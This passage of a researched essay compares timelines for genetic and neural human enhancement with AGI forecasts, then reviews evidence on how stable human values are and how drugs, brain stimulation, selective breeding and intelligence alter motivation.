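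At least one other American company, Preventive, is active, and it has raised about $30 million from investors including Altman, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). Some supporters of the field do want cleverer children, and about 100 people met in Berkeley in June 2025 to discuss such possibilities, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Manhattan Genomics, one of the start-ups that article covers, shut down in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one founder then started Origin.

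Correcting one faulty gene is also much easier than raising IQ, which thousands of variants affect slightly. To raise IQ, scientists would have to edit many places in the genome at once without damaging the cell. They would also need to know which variants cause the difference, whereas a polygenic score often relies on nearby variants that tend to be inherited with them. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

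### Restoring lost function and raising ability

Brain-computer interfaces work in adults, so they would avoid the wait for children to grow up. So far they have helped people with paralysis do things that healthy people can already do. By September 2025 Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, had put its device into 12 people with severe paralysis, who used it to control computers and other equipment by thought. Another company, Synchron, had threaded a device through a vein to the brain in ten people, which avoids open brain surgery.

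Even the best brain implants for speech are far from enhancement. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), Card and colleagues described a man who had almost lost the ability to speak because of motor neurone disease. His implant picked up signals through 256 electrodes as he tried to talk, and a computer turned them into words with about 97% accuracy. He could hold a conversation at about 32 words a minute, which was a huge improvement for him, but healthy people talk at around 150.

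An implant would enhance a healthy person's abilities only if it worked better than eyes, ears, hands and a good computer. None of these trials was designed to achieve that. A very useful interface might also require AI that was already close to AGI.

The same distinction applies to cheaper ways of improving intelligence. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay *New cause area* claimed that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity, can raise people's IQ for less than a dollar a point. A $50,000 cycle of embryo selection that adds seven points costs about $7,000 a point. Benson-Tilsen welcomed the idea but replied that lead can be removed only once. Preventing lead poisoning lets people reach the intelligence they would otherwise have had, but it can't produce many more people like von Neumann, which is what Benson-Tilsen wants.

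### Twenty years of childhood

A child conceived today with the best embryo technology anyone has imagined would be eight in 2035, which Millidge calls a long timeline for AGI. Better laboratory technology would not make the child grow up much faster.

Millidge expects society to need 15 to 30 years to deploy the technology widely, and at least another 20 before the children contribute much to science. They would then need some years to solve the problems people wanted them for. In total, he expects this to take at least 40 to 50 years, until about 2065 to 2075. The industrial programme he envisions needs several new technologies at once, and he thinks cheap, reliable embryo sequencing is the closest to ready. As of late 2025, he knew of no animal embryo that had developed from fertilisation to birth entirely in an artificial womb.

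Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful, partly because he doesn't need all of this, since a few thousand enhanced children could grow in ordinary wombs. He guesses that with $200 million to $1 billion, researchers might develop the technology for strong genetic enhancement within five to ten years. He allows another 15 to 20 years for the children to grow up, because von Neumann was making important contributions to mathematics at about 20. The total is 20 to 30 years, though he expects regulation and slow uptake to add more.

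He also thinks people are too sure that AGI will come soon. *New cause area* argues that nobody should be more than 80% confident that it will arrive within 15 years. The table shows what this limit implies if the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year. It gives the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived when the first enhanced people are ready.

| Enhanced adults ready in | If AGI is 50% likely within 15 years | If AGI is 80% likely within 15 years |
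|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 31% | 7% |
| 40 years | 16% | 1.4% |
| 50 years | 10% | 0.5% |

Even with Benson-Tilsen's faster schedule and the more cautious forecast, AGI comes first about two times in three. The real chance of AGI arriving in any given year may change over time. If present methods stall, for instance, AGI might be much further away than it looks, and the figures for 40 and 50 years would be too low.

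However, Benson-Tilsen doesn't claim that enhancement will probably arrive first. He says that having it in 40 years rather than 50 would reduce the risk of human extinction by something like a percentage point, even for people who expect AGI fairly soon. The table makes this plausible. In its middle column, AGI has about a 6% chance of arriving between years 40 and 50. If enhanced people could prevent a catastrophe in one in six of those cases, having them ten years earlier would reduce the risk by one percentage point. The table doesn't show whether they could, but speeding up enhancement could be worthwhile even if AGI will probably arrive first.

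### Whether AI would speed up the biology

AI is already helping with some of the research. Origin, for example, takes gene editors designed with AI and tests them on cells that carry disease-causing mutations. Better AI might find causal genetic variants, improve editing and plan experiments to turn skin cells into eggs.

But AI can speed up only the laboratory work, not the roughly 20 years enhanced children would take to grow up. If the laboratory work would take R years without AI, and AI makes it k times as fast, enhanced adults arrive after about R/k + 20 years. With Millidge's range of 15 to 30 years for R, a tenfold speed-up cuts the total from 35–50 years to about 22–23. A hundredfold speed-up would save only one to three more years.

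Some of the research is slow for the same reason. Researchers have to find out whether edited children stay healthy, and regulators may want to watch them grow up before allowing larger changes. One of Benson-Tilsen's readers expects that researchers would first have to wait for a lightly modified generation to reach adulthood, and guesses that even a gain of 20 or 30 IQ points would take about 50 years. Large genetic studies also need many people to give DNA and take good tests, and although AI can analyse the results, it can't easily replace the participants.

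An AI that could do 30 years of biology in three would probably be AGI or close to it, so the AI that would help enhancement most would arrive too late to change which comes first. It could still shorten the gap between AGI and enhancement, especially by finding treatments for adults. Another reader of *New cause area* recommends deliberately following this order, by first making a safe superintelligence and then using it to develop enhancement faster and more safely.

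### What would reverse the order

A treatment that worked in adults could remove the 20-year delay. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists articles on possible methods. One argues that gene editing in the brain might considerably increase adults' intelligence, and another speculates about brain-computer interfaces. Benson-Tilsen thinks that implants or signalling molecules could in theory be much faster than embryo methods. Nobody has shown that any of these methods would make a healthy adult much cleverer.

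AI progress could also stall because current methods stop improving or funding runs out. Millidge says that if this happened, people would need decades of hard work on biotechnology and regulation to get anything comparable. A stall would have to last a long time for human enhancement to arrive first, and the past year's results give little sign that one has begun.

The other possibility is that governments stop AI development on purpose. Benson-Tilsen considers a pause the top priority if AGI is close, and regards enhancement as a way to end the pause safely. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted about 25 days in total. To give enhanced children time to grow up, a pause would have to last at least 20 years, apply to every developer in the world and survive many changes of government.

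It would also require governments to reverse how they treat the two technologies now. American law forbids making a baby from an edited embryo, while companies can train new AI models without permission. Benson-Tilsen roughly estimates that about 45% of the public favours using reproductive genetics to prevent disease and only 30% to raise intelligence. Governments cautious enough to ban AGI for decades might well be cautious about embryo editing too.

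Enhancement might affect which technology arrives first even before any enhanced child grows up. Benson-Tilsen thinks a credible plan for enhancement would show people that they don't have to risk everything on AGI, and a similar argument appears on Yudkowsky and Soares's website. If human researchers were about to speed up medicine and science, companies would have less excuse for rushing. A reader replied that society was unlikely to give up AGI if it could get there first. Investors would have to choose enhanced children, who won't start work until the 2040s, over the next AI model, which they can expect to bring a return within months.

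## How stable human values are without new technology

Robin Hanson thinks culture can make humans want very different things, while Ben Garfinkel thinks biology strongly biases them towards certain values. Both claims are about people as they already are, so surveys, twin studies and the historical record can partly test them. In *Why Modernist Value Changes?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says the scale, scope and speed of modern changes in values seem unprecedented. But psychologists who compare countries keep finding much the same values in much the same order.

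### Values and rules that most societies share

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that guide people across many situations. He sorts them into ten types, including benevolence (care for people close to you), universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), tradition, security and power. The types form a circle in which neighbours, such as tradition and security, tend to be compatible, and opposites, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict.

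The circle seems to be much the same everywhere. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) used a questionnaire that splits the ten types into 19 narrower values. In answers from 53,472 people, across 32 language versions, the 19 values fell around the circle in exactly the order the theory predicts. This shows that people agree about which values conflict, such as humility and wealth, but not that they have the same priorities.

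Priorities are also fairly similar across cultures. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, schoolteachers from 56 and college students from 54. In all three sets, benevolence ranked first on average, followed by universalism and self-direction (independent thought and choice), and power ranked last. In 83% of the samples, the order of values correlated at least 0.80 with the worldwide average.

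Rankings with a correlation of 0.80 can still differ greatly. If a society moved benevolence from first place to sixth and kept the other nine values in order, its new ranking would have a rank correlation of 0.82 with the original. Teachers and students have also spent years in broadly similar schools, so their values may be more alike across countries than those of other people. Two people who both rank benevolence first may also disagree completely about who deserves it.

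Schwartz's team also checked whether the questionnaire left anything out. Researchers in 18 countries each added up to six values that mattered locally, and none of the additions revealed a new type of motivation. This is some of the better evidence that human values have a limited range, although starting from Schwartz's list may have influenced what the local researchers thought to add.

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the prediction that every society would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, repaying favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. The evidence was 3,460 paragraphs about morality from anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies. These paragraphs contained 962 moral judgments of the seven behaviours, and 961 were favourable. The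 exception was an anthropologist's report that the Chuuk, a people of Micronesia, admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one.

Most of the rules appeared in most of the societies. Respect for property appeared in 54 of the 60 but fairness in only nine, perhaps because the researchers defined fairness narrowly and the anthropologists had not set out to record it. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the study, objects that morality covers much besides cooperation, including sex and the treatment of the dead. He also points out that Curry and colleagues don't say which moral judgments are innate and which people learn.

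The researchers could record only whether a society approved of a behaviour, not how strongly it approved or what happened when two rules conflicted. They had the impression that societies ranked the rules differently. Some put family before the wider group and others did the reverse, and in some the duty to take revenge outweighed the wish for peace. Societies also varied in who could own what, and some people owned other people.

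It isn't clear how much of this agreement comes from biology. Schwartz and Bardi explain the common ranking partly by what any society needs to function, and Curry and colleagues describe morality as biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. If every group has to stop its members from robbing one another, every group will probably condemn theft, whether or not evolution prepared people to do so. Garfinkel's argument depends on the biological explanation, because values that rest on shared problems might weaken if technology removed those problems.

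### What heritability does and doesn't show

Twin studies estimate how much genes contribute to the differences between people's values. Identical twins have virtually the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some value, researchers attribute the extra likeness to genes. The simplest estimate of heritability is

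2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins).

If the correlation is 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins, heritability is 40%. Shared upbringing accounts for another 10% of the variation, and the remaining 50% comes from experiences that only one twin had and from measurement error. The heritability estimate is too high if identical twins have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins do.

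Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all the published twin studies of values. In most of them, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins, and the statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. Growing up in the same family generally mattered less than genes. Genes seem to matter even in childhood. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, in *Values in Middle Childhood*, studied 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins and estimated heritabilities of 29% to 47% for three of four broad groups of values. The fourth, openness to change, was not heritable at that age. These estimates are rough because the study had so few pairs.

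Genes also seem to influence how impartial people are. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* describes Bates's analysis of data on 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. Commitment to everyone's wellbeing, without favouring any person or group, had a heritability of 58%. This figure might seem to support Persson and Savulescu's view that people are too partial for longtermism to spread widely.

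But high heritability doesn't show that a trait is fixed. Suppose researchers in two countries score people from 0 to 100 on how important they think it is for children to obey. In each country, genetic differences contribute 60 to the variance of the scores and environmental differences contribute 40:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic variance | 60 | 60 |
| Environmental variance | 40 | 40 |
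| Heritability | 60% | 60% |
| Average score | 60 | 40 |

The two populations have the same genes on average, but Country A is poorer and has recently been through a war. The whole gap of 20 points, or two standard deviations, therefore comes from the environment. If families in Country B adopted babies from Country A, the children would grow up to score 40 on average. We can't infer the cause of the gap from heritability, which depends only on differences within each country. The same would be true of a gap between one country's scores at two dates a century apart.

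Heritability can also change without any change in how genes work. If Country B made its homes and schools more alike and the environmental variance fell from 40 to 10, heritability would rise to 60/70, or 86%, but a war could still shift the average.

Finding that a trait is heritable isn't surprising. In *How much variation in human behavior is due to variation* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021), a biologist says he knows of only three animal studies, out of thousands, that looked for genetic influence on the variation in a trait and found none. Two of the three were his own, on traits such as whether a fly has more bristles on one side than the other.

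Conversely, biology can fix a trait without making it heritable. Genes give nearly everyone two legs, but when people have fewer, the cause is usually an accident or surgery, so the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero. If biology makes nearly all parents love their children, as Garfinkel might argue, twin studies could fail to detect most of that influence, because they explain differences between people rather than what people have in common. High heritability matters more for embryo selection, which depends on it.

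### Whether adults change their minds

A person's answers to a survey often change from one interview to the next, but not every change lasts. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two simple models of what happens between interviews. In the updating model, a person's answer at time t is

y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t),

where v(t) is the effect of whatever has happened since the last interview. Each change becomes part of the starting point for the next answer. In the settled model, the answer is

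y(t) = U + v(t),

where U is a personal baseline that formed earlier in life. Events can still push someone away from their baseline, but the effect wears off. When researchers interview people three times, the two models make different predictions. If people update, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If they are settled, the first two answers should predict it equally well.

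Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which the same Americans answered three times over four years, in panels running from 2006 to 2014. They found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the questions (about 40%), including many about abortion, civil liberties, race and gender. Lasting change was rare on most of the others.

For example, 2,259 people said in all three interviews whether a woman pregnant after rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Between the first two interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. If every change had been temporary or a mistake, about 129 of the 257 would have kept the new answer in the third interview by chance. But 147 did, and Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This estimate is probably too low, because the expected 129 also include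 some people who really changed their minds. If everyone who really changed kept the new answer and half of the rest did so by chance, about 37 people, or 1.6%, changed their minds.

Changes lasted longer when something outside the person supported them. For example, someone who starts going to church makes friends there, and someone who buys a gun still has it two years later. Confidence in the people running the federal government showed the most lasting change, partly because the president had changed. On 14 of the questions, people aged 30 or under made more lasting changes than older people, and on some of these, such as whether most people can be trusted, people over 30 showed no lasting change.

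Studies that follow people for longer find more change. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels. One followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, and the other drew on 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. All the broad groups of values measured kept changing up to about age 40. As people grew older, they put more weight on helping others and on security and tradition, and less on success and power. The second panel's questions were not designed to measure Schwartz's values, so they match those values only approximately.

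*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six long-running panels, also disputes the claim that lasting change is rare after youth. It proposes that early experiences leave a strong mark but that adults can still adapt when their lives change. But most studies that follow adults' values do so for three years or less, according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*.

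These results conflict less than they seem to. If 1.6% of adults made a lasting change in every two-year period, and all adults were equally likely to do so, about 28% would change at least once in 40 years, but a four-year study would still detect very little change. Kiley and Vaisey's method also doesn't detect changes that move everyone's answers in the same direction by the same amount, and much of the change the German researchers found is shared in this way.

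Even large changes in people's values as they age have little effect on a society's values over time when each generation goes through the same changes. If everyone becomes more traditional at 35, for example, but new young adults always replace those who have aged, the national average stays the same.

*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that values people consider highly important are generally much more stable than those they consider less important. Teenagers' values are less settled. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* measured how well young people kept their rank relative to one another on each value over three years, on a scale where 1 would mean that nobody's rank changed. The results ranged from 0.30 for freedom of action to 0.56 for obeying rules.

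### How a society can change when its members don't

Even if no adult ever changed their mind, a society's values could change quickly, because older people die and younger people take their place. Suppose people spend 60 years as adults and the same number reach adulthood every year. At first, 20% of adults approve of divorce, but 80% of each year's new adults do. Each year, one-sixtieth of adults are replaced by people who are 60 percentage points more likely to approve, so approval rises by one point. It reaches 40% after 20 years and 80% after 60.

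Kiley and Vaisey give an example of rapid change. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against marriage between people of different races. Three decades later, so few did that the survey dropped the question. Thirty years is long enough to replace about half the adult population. If supporters had been spread evenly across ages and had never changed their minds, they would still have made up more than 20% of adults, even if no new adults agreed with them. So the supporters were mostly old in 1972 or many of them changed their minds, and probably both.

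Hanson's belief that values change mostly as new people arrive therefore fits the American evidence fairly well, although some adults also change their values. Replacement also limits the speed of change, because it happens only as fast as people are born and die.

### What the World Values Survey shows

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart offered the best-known explanation of why each generation's values differ from the last. He argued that economic development shifts people's priorities from obedience to the group towards self-expression and individual choice. If people form their values while young, this shift lags behind development, because people who grew up poor keep many of their priorities after their country becomes rich. Hanson similarly argues that wealth has eased the pressures that once sustained farmers' values.

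Much of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has questioned people around the world since 1981. Christian Welzel, who worked with Inglehart, used it to study what he calls emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience. According to *Cultures and Persons*, Welzel found that these values rose in almost all the countries he studied, and fastest in advanced economies. Across 49 countries, growing wealth and rising emancipative values each predicted the other. If that finding holds, Garfinkel is only partly right that values follow technology and the economy. But many countries missed the early surveys, and Welzel filled some of the gaps by projecting later trends backwards.

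Economic growth has not made countries' values more alike. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They measured how widely countries' averages were spread on each of 40 values, and the spread increased for 27. It grew by 141% for views on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for views on euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children.

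Australia and Pakistan, for example, moved further apart on both obedience and divorce. When the survey first reached each country, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. On the scale of how justifiable divorce is, Australians went from 0.45 to 0.74 and Pakistanis from 0.10 to 0.15.

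Rich Western countries' values moved mostly in the same direction, and neighbouring countries grew more alike, so the changes were not random. Values drifting randomly and independently in each country would also have diverged, however. For the values that diverged most, the gap between countries widened most clearly up to the survey's fifth round and then levelled off. A pull back towards common human values or a pause in economic or political change might have caused this. Forty years is less than two generations, which is too short to show whether there is a limit to how far values can change.

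*Cultural Churn* measured how much each country's whole set of values shifted between survey rounds from 1989 to 2022, and found that the amount varied widely across 71 countries. Values also differ between countries much more on some subjects than on others. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?”* compared 147,260 people in 88 countries and found large cultural differences in religious values and sexuality.

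Rules about everyday behaviour have changed as well. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate it was to do things such as kiss, curse or laugh in settings such as a library, a bus or a funeral. In the 26 societies with comparable answers from a similar survey 20 years earlier, people had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. The new respondents had an average age of 27 and more than half were students, so the results may overstate how far whole societies have moved.

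### The abolition of slavery

The end of legal slavery is a much larger change than anything in these surveys. Babylonian law regulated slavery nearly 4,000 years ago, and many later societies practised it. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, the United States abolished slavery in 1865, and Brazil followed in 1888. In 1981, Mauritania became the last country to abolish it. After thousands of years, slavery became illegal everywhere within about seven generations, although many people are still forced to work.

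People could come to reject slavery without new drives or even a new moral rule. Nineteenth-century slaveholders defended slavery as a property right. Most people today still respect property, but they no longer believe a human being can be property. Curry and colleagues' evidence fits this pattern, because the same seven moral rules can support very different societies depending on whom and what people apply them to.

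Abolition is weaker evidence that people changed their minds. Enslaved people already believed that slavery was wrong. In Haiti they freed themselves by revolt, and in the United States slavery ended only after a civil war. Part of the change was therefore in whose values counted, which can shift much faster than what most people believe.

### How much has moved at each level

Drives have probably changed least, since human genes are nearly the same as they were in 1800. However, none of these studies measured drives directly. The moral rules that Curry and colleagues found also suggest that people in very different societies have similar desires, since a rule against theft is useful only where some people are tempted to steal.

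Personal values have changed more, but unevenly. People in most countries still rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, while opinions about obedience, divorce and homosexuality have changed greatly within a lifetime in some countries and barely at all in others. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) found that people's general values influenced their attitudes on particular subjects, such as marriage and income equality, more than those attitudes influenced their values, though both effects were small.

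Social norms have changed most. Support for laws against interracial marriage went from a respectable opinion to a rare one in 30 years, and slavery, once common, is now illegal everywhere.

Hanson is right that human values can change a great deal without AI, that most of the change is unplanned and that much of it comes with new generations. But the evidence doesn't support his stronger claim that there is no obvious limit to how far values can change. No society in Curry and colleagues' sample rejected any of the seven rules, and Schwartz's colleagues found no new kind of motivation in 18 countries.

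Garfinkel claims that humans have a strong bias towards certain values. This is plausible for drives and for the general list of things people care about, but much weaker for how people rank those things and whom they care about, and both of these decided whether a society kept slaves. He also claims that biology causes the bias, which is less certain than the bias itself. Everyone in these studies had an unedited human brain, but they also lived in societies where people needed one another's work and protection, and nobody has been able to separate the two influences.

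## What drugs, implants and genetic selection do to motivation

Medical treatments that act on the brain offer a partial test of how far biology, rather than society, shapes what people want. The patient's society stays the same, so any new desire probably comes from the change in biology.

### Drugs that create or weaken cravings

Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate it. Some start to gamble, shop, binge on food or seek sex in ways they can't control. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) explains that researchers link these compulsions to the stimulation of dopamine receptors in the brain's reward pathways.

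Daniel Weintraub and colleagues assessed 3,090 Parkinson's patients in a study published in 2010. According to an early report by MDedge, a medical news site, 17% of those taking dopamine agonists had an impulse control disorder at the time, against 7% of the others. Compulsive buying affected 7.2% of those on agonists and 2.9% of the others, and binge eating affected 5.6% and 1.7%. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found similar overall rates among 470 patients in Luxembourg, with 15.4% affected on agonists and 6.9% off them.

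The share of patients who develop impulse control disorders is much higher over several years. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2018) followed patients for up to five years. Among those with no disorder at the start, an estimated 51.5% of dopamine agonist users developed one within five years, compared with 12.4% of patients who had never taken the drugs. The second figure is rough because only 55 of the study's 411 patients had never taken an agonist.

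Doctors choose who gets these drugs, so the two groups may have differed before treatment. But the risk rose with both the dose and the length of treatment, and the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking the drugs. Levodopa, the other main dopamine drug for Parkinson's, showed no strong link. These findings make it hard to attribute the disorders to the disease alone.

The rates depend on where researchers draw the line between a habit and a disorder. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study, found an impulse-control disorder in only 1.6% of people without Parkinson's. *Evolution of impulsive–compulsive behaviors and cognition in Parkinson’s disease* counted a wider range of behaviour over four years, and 17.9% of its comparison group reported some. The Spanish study also found that affected patients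 more often had an impulsive personality or a similar problem before their illness, so for some patients the drug probably strengthened a wish they already had.

A patient who gambles away his savings may still think that gambling is foolish. The drug has then changed a drive but not his personal values, at least at first. Persson and Savulescu describe a similar gap between belief and motivation. The change is also usually reversible. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that most of these behaviours were more common among current users of agonists than among people who had stopped.

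Other drugs weaken cravings. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic, imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. In a study published in 2025, Christian Hendershot and colleagues gave 48 adults with alcohol use disorder either low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. The people on semaglutide craved alcohol less and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on about as many days. This result is more interesting than the usual weight-loss case because none of the volunteers had been seeking treatment for their drinking, whereas weight-loss patients take the drug because they already want to eat less.

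### Drugs and moral choices

The psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues have tested whether common drugs change how people treat one another. In a 2010 experiment, healthy volunteers took a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin. They became less willing to approve of killing one person to save several others, and less likely to reject an unfair offer in a game where rejection left both players with nothing.

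In 2015 Crockett's team measured concern for others by letting volunteers pay to reduce the number of painful electric shocks that they or a stranger would receive. On placebo, people paid about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. On citalopram, they paid 60 and 73 pence. Volunteers who took levodopa paid about 35 pence in both cases.

Citalopram made people more averse to pain in general, and they still paid about a fifth more to spare a stranger than to spare themselves. Levodopa removed that extra concern for the stranger. Both effects came from a single dose in a laboratory, and nobody knows whether they would last for years or hold when they conflicted with the interests of the person's own family. It is also unclear whether citalopram improved anyone morally, since a utilitarian would say that refusing to sacrifice one person for several is a mistake.

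Some drugs that people take as cognitive enhancers may work partly through motivation. Andrew Westbrook and colleagues reported in 2020 that methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, made volunteers more willing to choose demanding mental tasks, because they gave more weight to the reward and less to the effort. A student who takes it before an exam may temporarily care more about studying without being cleverer. In that case, the change in motivation is how the drug enhances performance, so it is hard to call it a side effect.

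### Implants that stimulate the brain

Implants that let people with paralysis control computers mainly record brain signals, so there is little reason to expect them to change anyone's desires. Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses into the brain through electrodes. Doctors use it to treat Parkinson's disease and sometimes severe obsessive-compulsive disorder.

A few case reports describe striking changes. One Dutch patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder had never cared much for Johnny Cash, but he began to listen to almost nothing else after surgeons implanted electrodes in a part of his brain involved in reward. When the batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. This is about as close as medicine has come to the surgeon Dearnaley imagines, who makes someone a devoted fan of the Golden Gate Bridge.

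Stimulation relieved another Dutch patient's Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. With the device off, he could think clearly but was too disabled to leave his bed. His doctors asked him to choose while the device was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. The doctors had to decide which version of the patient should make the choice. Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem for AI systems that serve people whose preferences change.

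Researchers are much less certain how often stimulation changes people in this way. The ethicist Frédéric Gilbert and two colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles in 2018 and found that claims about changes in personality, identity and autonomy had multiplied, while very few studies had tested them. Ethicists were largely citing one another and the same few cases. The lack of tests doesn't show that such changes are rare. To find out how common they are, researchers would need to assess many patients before surgery and again with the device on and off, ideally without telling them whether it was on. They would also have to separate the effects of stimulation from the effects of taking less medication and the relief of being able to walk again.

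### Breeding foxes for tameness

Selection can change temperament without drugs or surgery. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes on a farm in Siberia, choosing as parents the ones that were calmest around people. His successor, Lyudmila Trut, reported in 1999 that the breeders had typically let no more than 5% of males and about 20% of females reproduce. The keepers limited the foxes' contact with people so that training wouldn't explain the results.

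After ten generations, 18% of the fox pups were in the tamest class, which whimpered for human attention and licked their keepers. That share rose to 35% after 20 generations and to 70–80% by the time of Trut's report, after some 30 to 35 generations. Her team had also bred foxes for aggression. When they moved embryos from aggressive mothers into tame ones, the pups still grew up aggressive.

Animal breeders predict such changes by multiplying a trait's heritability by how far the chosen parents differ from the average. If they breed from the top 5% of males and 20% of females, the parents average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Trut put the heritability of the foxes' response to people at about 35%, so the average should move by about 0.6 standard deviations (0.35 × 1.7) each generation. Ten generations at that rate would move the average well outside the original range.

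Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged the experiment's history in 2019. The foxes were descended from fur-farm animals in eastern Canada and were not wild when the experiment began. People had bred foxes on those farms since the late nineteenth century, and some were already friendly or had the white patches that later accounts attributed to Belyaev's selection. The critique mainly disputed the theory that tameness brings floppy ears, spotted coats and other traits with it. Lord and colleagues didn't deny that selection had made the foxes tamer, but the change was smaller than in the usual story, where a wild animal becomes a pet within a human lifetime.

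In 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues found that the tame foxes' pups followed a pointing finger to hidden food as well as dog puppies did, and better than pups from a line not selected for tameness. Breeders had selected only for temperament, but a social skill had changed too. In human enhancement the reverse might happen, because parents would select for ability and might also change temperament.

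### Intelligence and political attitudes

The best evidence on whether intelligence affects what people value comes from research on political attitudes. In *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (2024), Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues studied more than 300 American families, some with adopted children. The children took IQ tests at about 15 and answered questions about their political attitudes at about 32.

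Participants who scored one standard deviation (15 points) higher on the IQ test were on average 0.35 standard deviations further left on a combined political scale. Upbringing could explain some of this, so Edwards and colleagues also compared siblings, and the difference shrank to 0.26. On the separate scales, the sibling with the higher IQ was 0.28 standard deviations more socially liberal and 0.35 less authoritarian. Both differences remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for education and income, so university and a higher salary probably don't fully explain them.

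They then used polygenic scores for cognitive performance. Children inherit a random selection of each parent's genetic variants, so upbringing can't explain why a child's score differs from the parents' average. Using this difference as a natural experiment, they estimated a larger leftward shift of 0.54 standard deviations for each standard deviation of IQ. Edwards and colleagues warn that this estimate is probably too high. Their sample gave them only about a 40% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate its size. Some of the variants might also affect politics through something other than intelligence, such as personality.

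If the sibling estimate is right, a gain of 5 IQ points would move someone 0.09 standard deviations to the left. On an issue that divides the population evenly, a group with that gain would split about 53 to 47. A group with a gain of 50 points would split about 81 to 19, if the effect per point stayed the same over such a large range.

Ordinary cultural change has had a larger effect than a 5-point gain in IQ would. The authoritarianism scale includes a question on whether children should above all learn obedience. The share of Australians who value obedience in children fell from 39% to 18%, which is a shift of 0.64 standard deviations if the underlying attitude follows a bell curve. A 5-point gain in IQ would lower authoritarianism by about 0.12 standard deviations, so it would take a gain of about 27 points to match the Australian shift. The comparison is loose, since obedience is only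 part of the scale.

The direction of the effect may also depend on the society. Edwards and colleagues cite an earlier review that found more intelligent people slightly more conservative about taxes and spending, with a correlation of 0.07, but in their own sample more intelligent people were less conservative on these issues. *Associations of genetic variants for educational success with risk and time preferences* similarly reports that the link between education-related genetic variants and people's attitudes to risk and delay varies with their childhood environment. Intelligence may lead people towards whichever views their society's arguments and evidence favour. An enhanced generation's views might then shift in a different direction in another country or century.

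### How large the side effects of selection would be

Animal breeders also have a formula for what happens to one trait when they select for another. Applied to cognition and some other trait Y, it is

shift in Y = r × √h² × shift in cognition.

The shift in Y is measured in ordinary standard deviations and the shift in cognition in genetic standard deviations. The genetic correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how strongly variants that raise cognition also tend to raise Y. The heritability of Y is h², and its square root, h, converts a genetic change in Y into a change in the trait itself.

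Suppose that r is 0.2 and that heritability is 0.4 for Y and 0.6 for IQ. One genetic standard deviation of IQ is then 15 × √0.6, or 11.6 points. A 5-point gain is 0.43 genetic standard deviations, so it shifts Y by 0.2 × √0.4 × 0.43, or about 0.05 standard deviations. A 200-point gain is about 17 genetic standard deviations and would shift Y by about 2.2 standard deviations.

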